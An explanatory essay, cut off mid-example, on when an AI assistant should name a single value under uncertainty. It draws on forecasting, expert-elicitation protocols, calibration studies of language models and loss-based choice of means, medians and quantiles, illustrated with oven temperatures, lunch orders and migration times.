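# When an AI assistant should name one value despite uncertainty

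## What it means to commit to a value

People often ask an AI assistant for a quantity they are about to use, such as an oven temperature, a software timeout, a dose of medicine or the number of chairs to hire. The assistant is rarely certain of the right figure, but a committed answer names one value to act on, whether or not it also states how uncertain that value is. Deciding when to give such an answer and which value to name is a problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. Forecasters and doctors faced versions of this problem long before language models existed.

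Suppose a user asks what temperature to roast chopped carrots and parsnips at, and the assistant replies, "160 to 220°C, depending on many factors." Nothing in the reply is false, but the user has to set the oven to one temperature. They pick a number, perhaps 190 because it is in the middle, or 220 because dinner is late. The choice is therefore made by the person who knows less about roasting. The assistant could have drawn on many recipes to judge which part of the range suits root vegetables and which factors matter, but it gave the user none of that information.

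The user also can't tell what the range means. Every temperature from 160 to 220°C may give a decent result, in which case the user can pick any of them. Or there may be one best temperature within the range that the assistant doesn't know, in which case 160 could be a poor choice. Or the best temperature may differ between ovens and dishes, and the range covers all of them, including many irrelevant to this tray of carrots. A reader can use a range only if they know whether it shows where the right answer may lie or which choices are acceptable.

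### Estimates and recommendations

An assistant gives an estimate when it states what a quantity is or will be, and a recommendation when it states what value the user should set, take or buy. The answer to "How many people will come to the lunch?" is an estimate, and the answer to "How many meals should I order?" is a recommendation. The two are easy to confuse because they come in similar units and are sometimes the same number.

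*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) formally distinguishes the possible outcomes from the possible actions in a decision problem. The problem also includes a probability distribution over the outcomes and a loss function that measures how bad each action would be under each outcome. Point forecasting, which means naming a single number for an uncertain quantity, is the special case where the outcomes and actions are the same set, because the forecaster's only action is to name an outcome. In the lunch example, the outcomes are head counts and the actions are orders, and the best order need not equal the most likely head count.

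An adviser can be unsure of an estimate and still be firm about the recommendation. Suppose a host has invited 50 people and the adviser thinks that anywhere from 30 to 50 will come. That is a poor estimate, but if the caterer sells only trays that feed 25, one tray is too few and two are enough for any number in that range. The adviser can say "Order two trays" without hedging, and better information about attendance would not change the recommendation unless it showed that 25 or fewer people would come. Conversely, a cook may know exactly what core temperature makes a steak rare and what makes it medium, and still have no idea which to recommend to a stranger.

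Many panels that write clinical guidelines make this separation by using GRADE, a system that rates the certainty of the evidence and the strength of the recommendation on separate scales. According to *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025), a panel makes a strong recommendation when a treatment's desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, and a conditional one when the balance is less clear. The two ratings are still linked, since *Core GRADE 7* generally reserves strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty and allows exceptions only in special circumstances. The guideline-writing platform MAGICapp lists five such exceptions. Its *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* describes them as cases where the panel would feel little regret if later evidence proved it wrong. This condition is weaker than the one in the catering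 example, where two trays is the right order whatever the head count, because a low-regret recommendation may well turn out to be mistaken.

### The forms an answer can take

An assistant that has to answer the question about the vegetables has roughly six options.

| Form | Example | What the user does next |
|---|---|---|
| A value alone | "Set it to 200°C." | Sets the dial |
| A value with a range | "Set it to 200°C. Anything from 190 to 210°C will work." | Sets the dial, knowing how much room there is |
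| A range alone | "160 to 220°C." | Chooses a number |
| A conditional value | "200°C, or 180°C in a fan oven." | Checks the oven, then sets the dial |
| A question back | "Is it a fan oven?" | Replies, waits, then sets the dial |
| Declining to answer | "I can't give a temperature for this. Follow your recipe." | Looks elsewhere |

The range in the second row covers acceptable choices. The sentence "Set it to 200°C, though the best temperature could be anywhere from 180 to 220°C" has the same form, but its range expresses uncertainty about which temperature is best.

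The first two forms are committed answers. A conditional value is one only for users who can tell which condition applies. Someone who doesn't know whether their oven has a fan gets two numbers instead of one. Each yes-or-no condition can also double the number of values, so three conditions can leave the user with a table of eight.

An assistant can combine these forms, and developers' guidelines allow it. OpenAI (2025), for example, lets its models mix a question with an informed guess and a statement of assumptions. If an assistant says "Set it to 200°C for now. Is it a fan oven?", the oven can heat up while the user checks.

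*Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes three bad extremes that missing information can push an assistant towards. The assistant may ask so many questions that the user loses interest. It may ask nothing and give an answer so vague or so long that it covers every possibility, as with "160 to 220°C". Or it may fill the gaps with its own assumptions without stating them. A bare "200°C" can be an example of this last failure. If the figure assumes an oven without a fan and the user's oven has one, the parsnips will burn at the edges, and the answer won't have told the user to lower the temperature.

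The discussion so far has treated advice as a recommendation for some option. *What types of advice do decision-makers prefer?* (Dalal and Bonaccio, 2010) points out that research on advice has mostly done the same, and it adds three other types: recommendations against an option, information about the options, and advice on how to decide. For quantities, "don't go above 220°C" is a recommendation against, an estimate of attendance is information, and "start low and check every ten minutes" is advice on how to decide. Each can be useful, but only the last tells the user where to set the dial now, because it names a starting value, though a loose one.

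### Committing without pretending to be sure

An answer can commit to one value and still express as much uncertainty as is warranted. For example, "Set it to 200°C. Ovens vary, so check after 25 minutes" gives one temperature while making clear that it may be off. Hedges such as "probably" or "I'm not sure, but" also lower the stated confidence without changing the value.

False certainty means expressing more confidence than one has grounds for, and it is a separate fault from failing to name a value. One example is "200°C is the correct temperature". Another is "between 41 and 43 people will come" from an adviser with little idea who is coming, even though a range looks more modest. The opposite fault is expressing less confidence than one has grounds for, as when an assistant has a usable figure but answers "it depends".

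An assistant that says it is "fairly sure" about roasting vegetables at 200°C could mean that they will roast well or that no other temperature would be better. The user mostly cares whether they will roast well, and an adviser can be very confident of that. Hardly anyone could be sure that 200°C is the best possible temperature for a particular tray and oven, since 195°C or 210°C might be slightly better, so an assistant that judges its confidence by that standard will sound much less sure than it needs to.

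The second claim closely resembles an idea in work on AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) describes a method in which the agent reports how confident it is that its next action "moves toward task completion", given its current understanding of the task. Because an agent can be confident about an action and still have misunderstood what the user wanted, it separately reports whether the user has fully specified the request.

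### Where the uncertainty comes from

An assistant may be unsure about the world, the user's situation, or the user's preferences. If the user is roasting parsnips, for example, how quickly parsnips brown at 200°C is a fact about the world, whether the oven has a fan is a fact about the situation, and whether the user likes them soft or charred is a preference.

Questions about the world, the situation and the user's preferences need different remedies. A search or a better-trained model can settle many questions about the world, though nobody can be sure of some answers, such as whether it will rain on the day of an outdoor lunch. The user can often settle a question about the situation by looking, but Kirchhof and colleagues note that the user may lack the information too. Few people whose thermostat reads ten degrees high know that it does. Only the user can settle a question of preference.

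More training does not remove uncertainty about the user. Kirchhof and colleagues argue this for what they call underspecification, where the user has left out part of the task or its context. In their example, someone asks when the first Harry Potter film came out but doesn't name a country. Even a model with every release date could not determine which one to give. The same is true of a model with a perfect theory of roasting but no information about the fan.

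Statisticians more often divide uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge would reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty, which it would not. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that this division works badly in conversation, because whether a gap is reducible depends on whether the assistant may still ask. The missing fact about the fan, for example, is reducible only if the assistant can ask about it before answering. If uncertainty is instead sorted by subject (world, situation, preference), the assistant at least knows where to look.

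Matsnev comes closer to separating the kinds of uncertainty by using two confidence scores. An agent shopping online may have low confidence because many shirts look alike, in which case it should proceed with care, or because the user wrote "find me a shirt" without giving a size or colour, in which case it should ask. A single score would not distinguish these cases. However, the score for the request still combines two kinds of uncertainty, because size is a fact about the user and colour is a matter of taste.

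When a user has no answer ready, they may have forgotten a fact, such as their shirt size, or they may not have formed a preference yet. *Types of uncertainty* (Bradley and Drechsler, 2013) separates uncertainty about the state of the world from ethical uncertainty, where the person deciding cannot put a precise value on the consequences. A host who has never thought about how much worse it is to run out of food than to throw some away has ethical uncertainty, and asking them for a figure will not produce one. The assistant can suggest a typical weighting, or it can show what each possible food order would lead to and let the host react.

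### The lunch in numbers

We can describe this fairly precisely using the terms probability distribution, quantile, loss and calibration. Suppose the caterer now sells single meals, so the host needs an exact number.

A probability distribution lists the values a quantity might take and how probable each one is. For the lunch, let the adviser give 10% to 30 guests, 20% to 35, 40% to 40, 20% to 45 and 10% to 50. (Real head counts fall in between as well. Steps of five keep the arithmetic short.)

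A quantile is the value below which a given share of the probability lies. When only separate values are possible, as here, one adds up their probabilities from the lowest value and stops at the first value where the total reaches that share. The running totals are 10%, 30%, 70%, 90% and 100%, so the 50% quantile, or median, is 40 guests and the 80% quantile is 45. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) calls each of these a "point summary" of the distribution, a single number used to represent the whole. The mean is another point summary, and here it is also 40.

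Loss measures how bad it is to use one value when another would have been best. Suppose the host counts each leftover meal as a loss of 5 and each guest without a meal as a loss of 20. Ordering 40 meals then gives a loss of 0 if 40 people come, 50 if 30 come (ten leftover meals) and 200 if 50 come (ten guests without a meal). The expected loss of an order is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability.

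| Order | 30 come (10%) | 35 come (20%) | 40 come (40%) | 45 come (20%) | 50 come (10%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 meals | 50 | 25 | 0 | 100 | 200 | 50 |
| 45 meals | 75 | 50 | 25 | 0 | 100 | 37.5 |
| 50 meals | 100 | 75 | 50 | 25 | 0 | 50 |

The most likely head count is 40, but the best order is 45 meals because the host minds a hungry guest more than a spare meal. A host who had the same beliefs about who will come but minded both equally should order 40.

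A bare "45" can therefore mislead even when it is good advice. Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who say that if forecasters are asked for their "best prediction" without a definition of "best", some may report a mean, others a median, and others a quantile that already allows for unequal costs. If the adviser means "order 45" and the host hears "45 will come", the host may add five for safety and order 50. The expected loss then rises back to 50, the same as if the host had ignored the costs and ordered the median.

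Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements prove right. If an adviser gives a 10% chance that 50 people will turn up for lunch and 50 do, that one lunch does not show the forecast was wrong. But over a hundred lunches with the same forecast, about ten should draw 50 guests. If thirty do, the adviser's probabilities were off, and so was the case for ordering 45. Matsnev checks agents the same way, by grouping tasks according to the agent's stated confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its actual success rate.

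The check applies to estimates and statements of confidence. "Order 45" contains neither, so it should be judged by the loss it leads to over many lunches, compared with the loss from other orders. If a host orders 45 meals and 35 guests arrive, the ten spare meals alone are no reason to think the advice was bad.

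## Working out how uncertain the value is

The advice to order 45 meals depended on a set of probabilities, such as a 10% chance that 50 guests would come. A host with records of past lunches could count how often that happened. Without records, the adviser has to turn general knowledge about guests and invitations into numbers, and people tend to do this badly if they write down whatever comes to mind. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) relies on experts where measurements are scarce. According to its *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014), unaided expert judgements are often biased, particularly judgements of how uncertain a quantity is. The guidance describes three procedures for expert elicitation, which means drawing out a specialist's knowledge as probabilities.

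### From knowledge to quantiles

EFSA's first procedure is a version of SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019), by one of SHELF's developers, describes a workshop where five specialists judged how common long-term illnesses would be among people in the UK aged 85 and over in 2035. The same steps work for the lunch.

The group begins by defining the quantity exactly, because people who read a question differently will give different answers even if they know the same things. "How many will come?" might or might not include a baby, or a guest who leaves before the food. Splitting the quantity into parts also helps. The total number of illnesses in 2035 depends on the current rate, the change in that rate and the future population. Good data existed for the current rate and the population, so the specialists had to judge only the change.

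Next, the organisers collect the evidence in a dossier. This guards against the availability bias, in which people give too much weight to whatever they remember easily, such as the one lunch that everybody attended. However, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, recommend withholding background information until the experts have made a first estimate, in case they anchor on it.

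Anchoring means starting from an available number and adjusting too little. O'Hagan demonstrated this by asking people on training courses about the number of Muslims in England and Wales. About 90 people gave the probability that it exceeded 8 million, then the probability that it exceeded 2 million. About 90 others answered in the reverse order. Those asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities on average for both figures.

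In SHELF, the facilitator who runs the session therefore asks experts for numbers and avoids suggesting any. Each expert privately writes down a lower and an upper limit, chosen so that a true value outside them would be very surprising. The facilitator then asks the expert to imagine being told that the true value lies just outside those limits. If the lunch adviser's lower limit is 25 and someone says that 23 guests came, the adviser should suspect a miscount. If the adviser would simply believe the report, the limit should be lower. Starting with the extremes makes experts consider the full span of possibilities, which helps prevent ranges that are too narrow.

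The expert then gives a median. The limits already given are anchors too, but they pull in opposite directions and should roughly cancel out. Next, the expert gives the quartiles, which are the 25% and 75% quantiles. Suppose the lunch adviser gives a median of 40 and quartiles of 36 and 44. This means the adviser thinks a count below 36 is about as likely as one between 36 and 40, and that the count is as likely to fall between 36 and 44 as outside that range.

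SHELF uses quartiles because people are poor at judging small probabilities. O'Hagan asked course participants how long to allow for a taxi ride to Heathrow. Some first gave a time they were 95% confident the ride would not exceed, and others first gave a time they were "almost sure" it would not exceed. Both groups' answers averaged about 90 minutes. People seem to treat a 95% limit as little more than "very likely", but they can judge directly whether two outcomes are equally likely.

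Finally, software fits a probability distribution to the answers, and the facilitator shows the experts what it implies so that they can revise their judgements. In the illness workshop, the fitted curve ruled out any fall of more than 2% in the rate. The experts knew this was not strictly true but accepted the curve as close enough.

### Does it help to give the limits first?

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) also starts with the limits. In its four-step question, experts give the lowest realistic value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the limits. An analyst then rescales every range to a common confidence level, usually 80% or 90%.

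Suppose an adviser gives a lower limit of 34, an upper limit of 49, a best guess of 40, and 60% confidence that the value lies between the limits. To turn this into an 80% range, the analyst multiplies each limit's distance from the best guess by 80/60. The lower distance grows from 6 to 8, which puts the lower limit at 32. The upper distance grows from 9 to 12, which puts the upper limit at 52, but the analyst cuts it to 50 because the host invited only 50 people.

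*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) reports three studies that tried the four-step question on 79 epidemiologists, ecologists and other specialists. The experts' 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time, which is less often than they should but better than in earlier research. In two of the studies, the four-step question also led to less overconfidence than a three-step version that fixed the confidence level in advance. The difference was 0.61 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 1.18, so the true difference could be anything from negligible to very large.

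These studies did not test whether the order of the questions matters. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, using three online experiments with 550 American and Canadian adults. Everyone was asked for the same four numbers for each of 18 questions, but half gave their best estimate first and half gave it last. The answers were all percentages. Some questions were about general knowledge, such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head. Others were about the survey's own respondents, such as the share who had petted a cat in the last three days, so nobody could look up the answer.

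| Experiment | Average error, best estimate first | Average error, best estimate last |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | 22.1 points | 20.5 points |
| 1b | 21.6 points | 19.7 points |
| 2 | 21.5 points | 20.1 points |

Mandel and colleagues tested whether giving the best estimate last improves accuracy. They ran nine tests, one for each type of question in each experiment. Eight showed no significant effect, and they concluded that the evidence for a benefit is weak. However, all nine differences favoured giving the best estimate last, and pooling the experiments gives an effect of 0.285 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.117 to 0.453. The benefit is probably real but small, a reduction of one or two points in an error of about 21.

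Mandel and colleagues doubt that this effect justifies asking people three extra questions. The extra questions take a language model very little computation, but the effect was found in survey respondents and may not carry over to a model. The order made no detectable difference to the ranges. When rescaled to 80% confidence, the ranges contained the true value in 65%, 67% and 62% of cases in the three experiments.

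### Combining several experts

An analyst who consults several experts has to combine their answers into one distribution. In SHELF, the experts discuss their differences and then agree on what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing them all. They can agree on this even if they still disagree with each other, but a senior or forceful member may sway the result. In IDEA, the experts also discuss their first answers, but each then gives a second answer privately, and the analyst averages the second answers.

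Discussion can make a group's estimate more accurate. In an example from Hemming and colleagues, six experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. Five put it at 0.5 or lower, but the sixth gave such a high figure that the group's average was 10.16. After the discussion, three experts revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true density of 0.14.

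A single extreme answer can distort a simple average, and extreme answers may be common. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, reports that the errors in experts' single-number forecasts appear to have very fat tails, meaning that enormous errors are far more frequent than under a bell curve. Averaging more forecasts may therefore not bring the result closer to a stable value.

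Cooke's method, the Classical Model, gives experts unequal weights. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* explains that each expert gives quantiles for the quantities of interest and for calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. The organisers use the calibration questions to score how well each expert's quantiles match the true answers and how informative the quantiles are, so an expert can't do well just by giving enormous ranges. *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments of twenty-first century sea-level rise”* adds that an expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and that experts below a threshold of statistical accuracy get no weight.

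Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 530 experts' answers to 580 calibration questions. Their baseline single-number estimate for each question combined the experts' medians with equal weight. Combining the experts' whole distributions and then taking the median improved on this by 46%, and weighting the experts by performance raised the improvement to 65%. So an adviser who plans to name only one value still has reason to ask each source how uncertain it is. These gains come from calibration questions, however, and O'Hagan points out that nobody has run the large experiment with real experts that could show which protocol is best.

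### Why people's ranges are too narrow

Studies that ask people for 95% ranges sometimes find that as few as 65% contain the truth. The usual explanation is that people are overconfident about what they know. Yaniv and Foster argued in *Graininess of judgment under uncertainty* (1995) that people instead trade accuracy against informativeness when they give a range. A plumber who says that a repair will cost "between £20 and £2,000" is almost certainly right but has told the customer almost nothing. People who are used to giving useful answers may give a narrow range even when a researcher asks for a 90% one, while privately doubting that it contains the truth.

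Several findings that Mandel and colleagues review fit this account. Budescu and Du found that investors' 90% ranges were too narrow, their 70% ranges about right and their 50% ranges too wide, which we would expect if people gave similar ranges whatever confidence level they were asked for. Teigen and Jørgensen found that people were less overconfident when they chose a confidence level for their range than when they produced a range for a set level. Soll and Klayman found that people did better when they judged the lower and upper limits separately, which means a narrow range is no longer the obvious way to be helpful.

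But the wish to be informative can't fully explain why people's ranges are too narrow. Participants in Mandel and colleagues' experiments chose their own confidence levels, so someone who wanted to give a narrow range could have said they were only 55% sure of it. Participants' average confidence was between 71% and 77%, and their rescaled ranges were still too narrow.

O'Hagan also raises the possibility that researchers pick general-knowledge questions with surprising answers. Hit rates in Mandel and colleagues' experiments were indeed somewhat lower for general knowledge than for most of the questions about survey respondents, but both fell short of 80%. The problem therefore seems to lie partly in how people answer and partly in what they believe. Better questions can help with how people answer, but only a comparison with past results will reveal mistaken beliefs.

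### How wide a language model's ranges are

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested language models in a similar way. Their benchmark, FermiEval, uses questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition, that call for rough estimates of quantities few people would know, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is the exponent of a power of ten, so the correct answer for the pennies is 13, meaning about 10 trillion. The researchers used 500 questions for adjusting their methods and another 500 for testing.

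GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model were asked for ranges at confidence levels from 90% to 99.8%. On average, their 99% ranges contained the truth only about 65% of the time. Asking for more confidence hardly helped. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the truth 63% of the time at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. This resembles the taxi experiment, where "95% confident" and "almost sure" produced the same answer. All three are small, inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025, so the 65% figure may not describe the much stronger models in use at the end of 2026.

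A model could contain the truth every time by giving absurdly wide ranges, so Epstein and colleagues also use the Winkler score, which penalises both width and misses. Lower is better. For a range with confidence level 1 − α, the score is

width + (2/α) × distance by which the range misses the truth.

For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so each unit by which the range misses adds 10 to the score. If an adviser gives a range of 35 to 45 guests and 42 come, the score is the width of the range, 10. If 48 come, the range misses by 3 and the score is 10 + 10 × 3 = 40.

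The table below shows the score for three possible 80% ranges for the number of lunch guests, calculated with the earlier probabilities (10% for 30 guests, 20% for 35, 40% for 40, 20% for 45 and 10% for 50).

| 80% range | Width | Average miss | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 to 42 | 4 | 2.8 | 32 |
| 35 to 45 | 10 | 1.0 | 20 |
| 20 to 60 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Lower scores are better, and the range that contains 80% of the probability has the lowest expected score. An adviser who wants a good score therefore has no reason to adjust the range in either direction.

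Epstein and colleagues then widened the models' ranges with a technique called conformal prediction, which uses past errors. Suppose the lunch adviser has given 80% ranges for nine earlier lunches. For each one, we record how far the head count fell outside the range, using a negative number if it fell inside. From lowest to highest, the results are −5, −4, −3, −2, 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10. To choose one of them, we add 1 to the number of lunches, take 80% of the total and round up if necessary. Here that is 80% of 10, or 8. The eighth result is 6, so the adviser moves both limits of the next range out by 6, and 35 to 45 becomes 29 to 51.

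If the new case is like the old ones, the widened range has at least an 80% chance of containing the true value, however poor the original ranges were. On FermiEval, this correction brought every model's coverage close to the requested level. At the 99% level, it cut the models' average Winkler score from about 293 to 119.

The researchers also tried estimating GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty from the probabilities it assigns to each possible answer as it writes. Ranges built this way contained the truth 85% of the time at the 90% level and 90% of the time at the 99% level. The model's internal probabilities were evidently more spread out than the ranges it stated, which recalls Yaniv and Foster's distinction between what people believe and what they choose to report. The 99% ranges still missed too often. At the 90% level the Winkler score got worse, because the added penalty for wider ranges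 was larger than the reduction in penalties for misses.

Epstein and colleagues propose that models have a "perception tunnel", meaning that each time a model answers, it uses only a slice of its full probability distribution and treats that slice as the whole. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, a stated 99% range covers 99% of 65%, or about 64%, and a stated 90% range covers about 59%. This would explain why coverage changes so little between stated confidence levels.

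The hypothesis also suggests a remedy. If each answer comes from a different slice of the model's distribution, one can ask for a 90% range many times, then take the 5% quantile of the lower limits and the 95% quantile of the upper limits. These approach the 90% limits of the full distribution. Averaging the limits would not work, because the average range would be about as narrow as a single one. The remedy depends on the hypothesis being right, and it recovers only the model's distribution, which may be wrong.

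### What an assistant can do

An assistant can't hold a workshop before answering a question about oven temperature, but the steps don't require a group. SHELF's developers say it needs only trivial changes for a single expert. O'Hagan notes that a scientist can act as both facilitator and expert, and an assistant could do the same.

EFSA's guidance also includes a way to decide how much effort to spend on estimating each quantity. As O'Hagan describes it, analysts start with a quick best estimate and a rough "likely" range for each one. They then vary each quantity across its range to see how much the final result changes, and save the full procedure for the quantities that matter. An assistant can make the same check. For instance, refining the attendance estimate wouldn't help with the caterer who sells only trays for 25.

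When the value does matter, the most direct step is to look it up. A manual may give a program's default timeout, for example, and introspection won't improve on that figure. But a published figure may be out of date or apply to a different case. A recipe that lists 200°C without specifying the type of oven is of limited use to someone with a fan oven. Finding a figure early can also bias the assistant's own estimate, so the assistant could make its estimate before searching and then investigate any large difference.

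A developer can also have the model answer the same question several times and check how much the answers vary. Widely scattered answers are a good reason for caution. Close agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right, because the samples all come from one model with one set of training data. If most of the recipes in that data assume an oven without a fan, the model may answer "200°C" ten times out of ten and be wrong each time for a user with a fan oven. The spread also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are, so a developer can make a model look more or less certain without changing what it has learned.

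The assistant can also estimate quantiles. The elicitation research suggests starting with plausible limits, then giving a median and quartiles, and not relying on a stated 99% range. Generating each limit in a separate run would prevent the model from anchoring on its previous answer. These methods are reasonable to try, but the evidence for them comes from studies of people. They also can't reveal a gap that the model has no information about, such as a recent change in a product's default setting.

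Widening ranges based on past errors can correct for such gaps on average, because it compares the model's answers with the truth. But by the rule above, a 99% range requires at least 99 past cases. Those cases must also resemble the new one, so errors about lunch attendance are of little use for setting a range on a drug dose. The simple version used on FermiEval adds the same amount to every range, so an easy question gets as much extra width as a hard one. It also leaves the best guess unchanged, even if nearly all past guesses were too low.

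Getting a record of how its past estimates turned out may be the hardest part for an assistant. A caterer soon learns how many people came to lunch, but an assistant that recommends an oven temperature for parsnips seldom learns whether it worked. Its developer can build a record from questions with known answers, as Epstein and colleagues did, but those questions may be easier or harder than the ones users ask.

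## Choosing which value to name

Even when an assistant has a probability distribution it can trust and knows how much each possible error would harm the user, a request for its "best guess" is ambiguous. Several different numbers from the same distribution could reasonably be called the best guess.

For example, a user asks how long a database migration will take. The assistant's distribution is lognormal, so the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. This shape suits many jobs, since none can take less than zero hours but some take much longer than expected. The median is 4 hours, and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.8.

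| Candidate | Calculation | Hours | Chance that the job takes longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode (most likely duration) | 4 × e^(−0.8²) | 2.1 | 79% |
| Median | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Mean | 4 × e^(0.8²/2) | 5.5 | 34% |
| 90% quantile | 4 × e^(1.28 × 0.8) | about 11 | 10% |

The largest of these values is five times the smallest, although the assistant's beliefs are the same in every row. The assistant needs to know the user's losses to choose among them. As with the lunch orders, the best choice is the value x with the lowest expected loss, written E[L(x, Y)], where L is the loss and Y is the unknown quantity. Statisticians call this value the Bayes act or Bayes rule.

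### How the loss determines the value

Often the loss grows in proportion to the error but at different rates in the two directions. Let each unit by which x is too low cost u, and each unit by which it is too high cost o. Raising x by one small unit saves u if the truth lies above x and costs o if it lies below. It is therefore worth raising x as long as

u × P(Y > x) is greater than o × P(Y ≤ x).

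The two sides balance when P(Y ≤ x) = u/(u + o), so the best value is the quantile at that level. If errors in both directions are penalized equally, which is called absolute loss, u/(u + o) is one half and the best value is the median.

Under squared loss, an error of four hours is sixteen times as bad as an error of one hour. The expected squared error of naming x equals the variance of the distribution plus (x − mean)². The assistant can't change the variance, so it minimizes the expected error by naming the mean, which makes the second term zero. A few very long migrations raise the mean because squared loss gives large errors so much weight. They don't affect the median, which depends only on how much probability lies on each side of it.

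The mode suits someone who gains only by being almost exactly right, as in an office sweepstake. Gneiting notes that if any guess within a distance c of the truth wins and all others lose, the best guess is the midpoint of the interval of length 2c that holds the most probability. As c shrinks, this midpoint approaches the mode. Gneiting did not know whether any loss function makes the mode itself the best answer for every distribution. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) lists the mode among the quantities for which no such function exists, citing a 2014 result by Heinrich.

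Few users should want the mode for the migration, because a job planned at 2.1 hours would overrun about four times in five. Someone planning their own afternoon, for whom an hour too many is as bad as an hour too few, should use 4 hours. Someone who only wants a figure within a factor of two of the truth should also use 4 hours, which has a 61% chance of being that close.

A manager budgeting for a hundred such migrations needs the mean, because the expected total is a hundred times the mean, or about 550 hours. A budget based on the median would be only 400 hours, probably far too few. If an hour of overrun is nine times as bad as an unused hour, someone announcing a maintenance window should announce the 90th percentile, 11 hours, because 9/(9 + 1) is 90%.

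The mean also depends on whether the assistant averages the migration's possible durations or its possible speeds in records per hour. The mean duration is 5.5 hours, but the mean speed corresponds to finishing in 2.9 hours. The median corresponds to 4 hours either way. An assistant that names a mean therefore has to consider whether the consequences for the user depend on duration or speed.

### Why a point forecast needs a stated target

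Gneiting shows how badly forecast evaluation can go wrong when nobody specifies the loss. In a simulation, three forecasters predict the daily value of a volatile asset 100,000 times. The statistician knows the process that generates the values and always forecasts the true mean. The optimist always says 5, and the pessimist always says 0.05. Their forecasts are then scored, and lower scores are better.

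| Average error measure | Statistician | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 5.07 | 22.73 | 7.61 |
| Absolute error | 0.97 | 4.35 | 0.96 |
| Error as a share of the true value | 258,000 | 1,396,000 | 14,000 |
| Error as a share of the forecast | 0.97 | 0.87 | 19.24 |

The statistician comes first only on squared error, the one measure in the table for which the mean is the best forecast. Gneiting then adds a fourth forecaster, "Mr. Bayes", who has the statistician's knowledge but adapts each forecast to the measure. He matches the statistician on squared error and beats everyone else on the other three measures. His forecast is less than half the mean for absolute error, more than twice the mean for error as a share of the forecast, and practically zero for error as a share of the true value.

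That last measure, the absolute percentage error, is common in business. In three of the four surveys that Gneiting summarises, between 44% and 52% of respondents used it. It favours low forecasts because a forecast of zero can never be more than 100% wrong, while a high forecast can be wrong by any percentage. For the migration, the figure that minimises the expected percentage error is 2.1 hours. An assistant trained to minimise percentage error would learn to underestimate how long most jobs take.

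Gneiting recommends either telling the forecaster the loss function in advance or asking for a particular quantity, such as the mean or the 90% quantile, and then scoring the answer with a measure that suits that quantity. Users rarely do either. When someone asks "How long will it take?", the assistant has to infer which quantity to give from what they plan to do with the answer.

### Recommending 47 meals for 40 expected guests

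Suppose the earlier lunch is now open to anyone, and attendance follows a bell curve with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 8. A missing meal costs the host 4 and a spare one costs 1, the same ratio as before. The best order is the 4/(4 + 1) = 80% quantile, which is 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, or 46.7. The assistant should recommend 47 meals, although it expects 40 people.

| Order | Average number missing | Average number spare | Expected loss |
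|---|---|---|---|
| 40 meals | 3.2 | 3.2 | 16.0 |
| 44 meals | 1.6 | 5.6 | 11.9 |
| 47 meals | 0.8 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| 50 meals | 0.4 | 10.4 | 12.0 |

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide how many newspapers to stock before knowing demand. The mathematics goes back at least to 1888, when the economist Francis Edgeworth used it to work out how much cash a bank should hold.

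The host should order seven extra meals only because attendance is uncertain. If the standard deviation were 4, the best order would be about 43, and if the host knew that exactly 40 people were coming, it would be 40. Two advisers with the same estimate but different uncertainty can therefore both be right to recommend different orders. The best order also depends on how much the host minds a missing meal compared with a spare one. A host who minds a missing meal nine times as much should order 50. An assistant that doesn't know the user's preference has to assume one or ask.

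The expected loss changes little near its minimum. Any order from 44 to 50 has an expected loss at most about 7% above the minimum, so the assistant does not need to be very precise about which number it names. This range is much narrower than the range of likely head counts, where the central 80% of the distribution runs from 30 to 50 guests.

### Recommending an option that is known not to be the best

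With 47 meals, there is some chance that exactly 47 people will come. But the right recommendation can be an option that is certain not to be the best. The philosopher Frank Jackson described such a case in 1991, and *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent* (Kiesewetter, 2011) quotes it in full. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint and three drugs to choose from. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill can't tell which.

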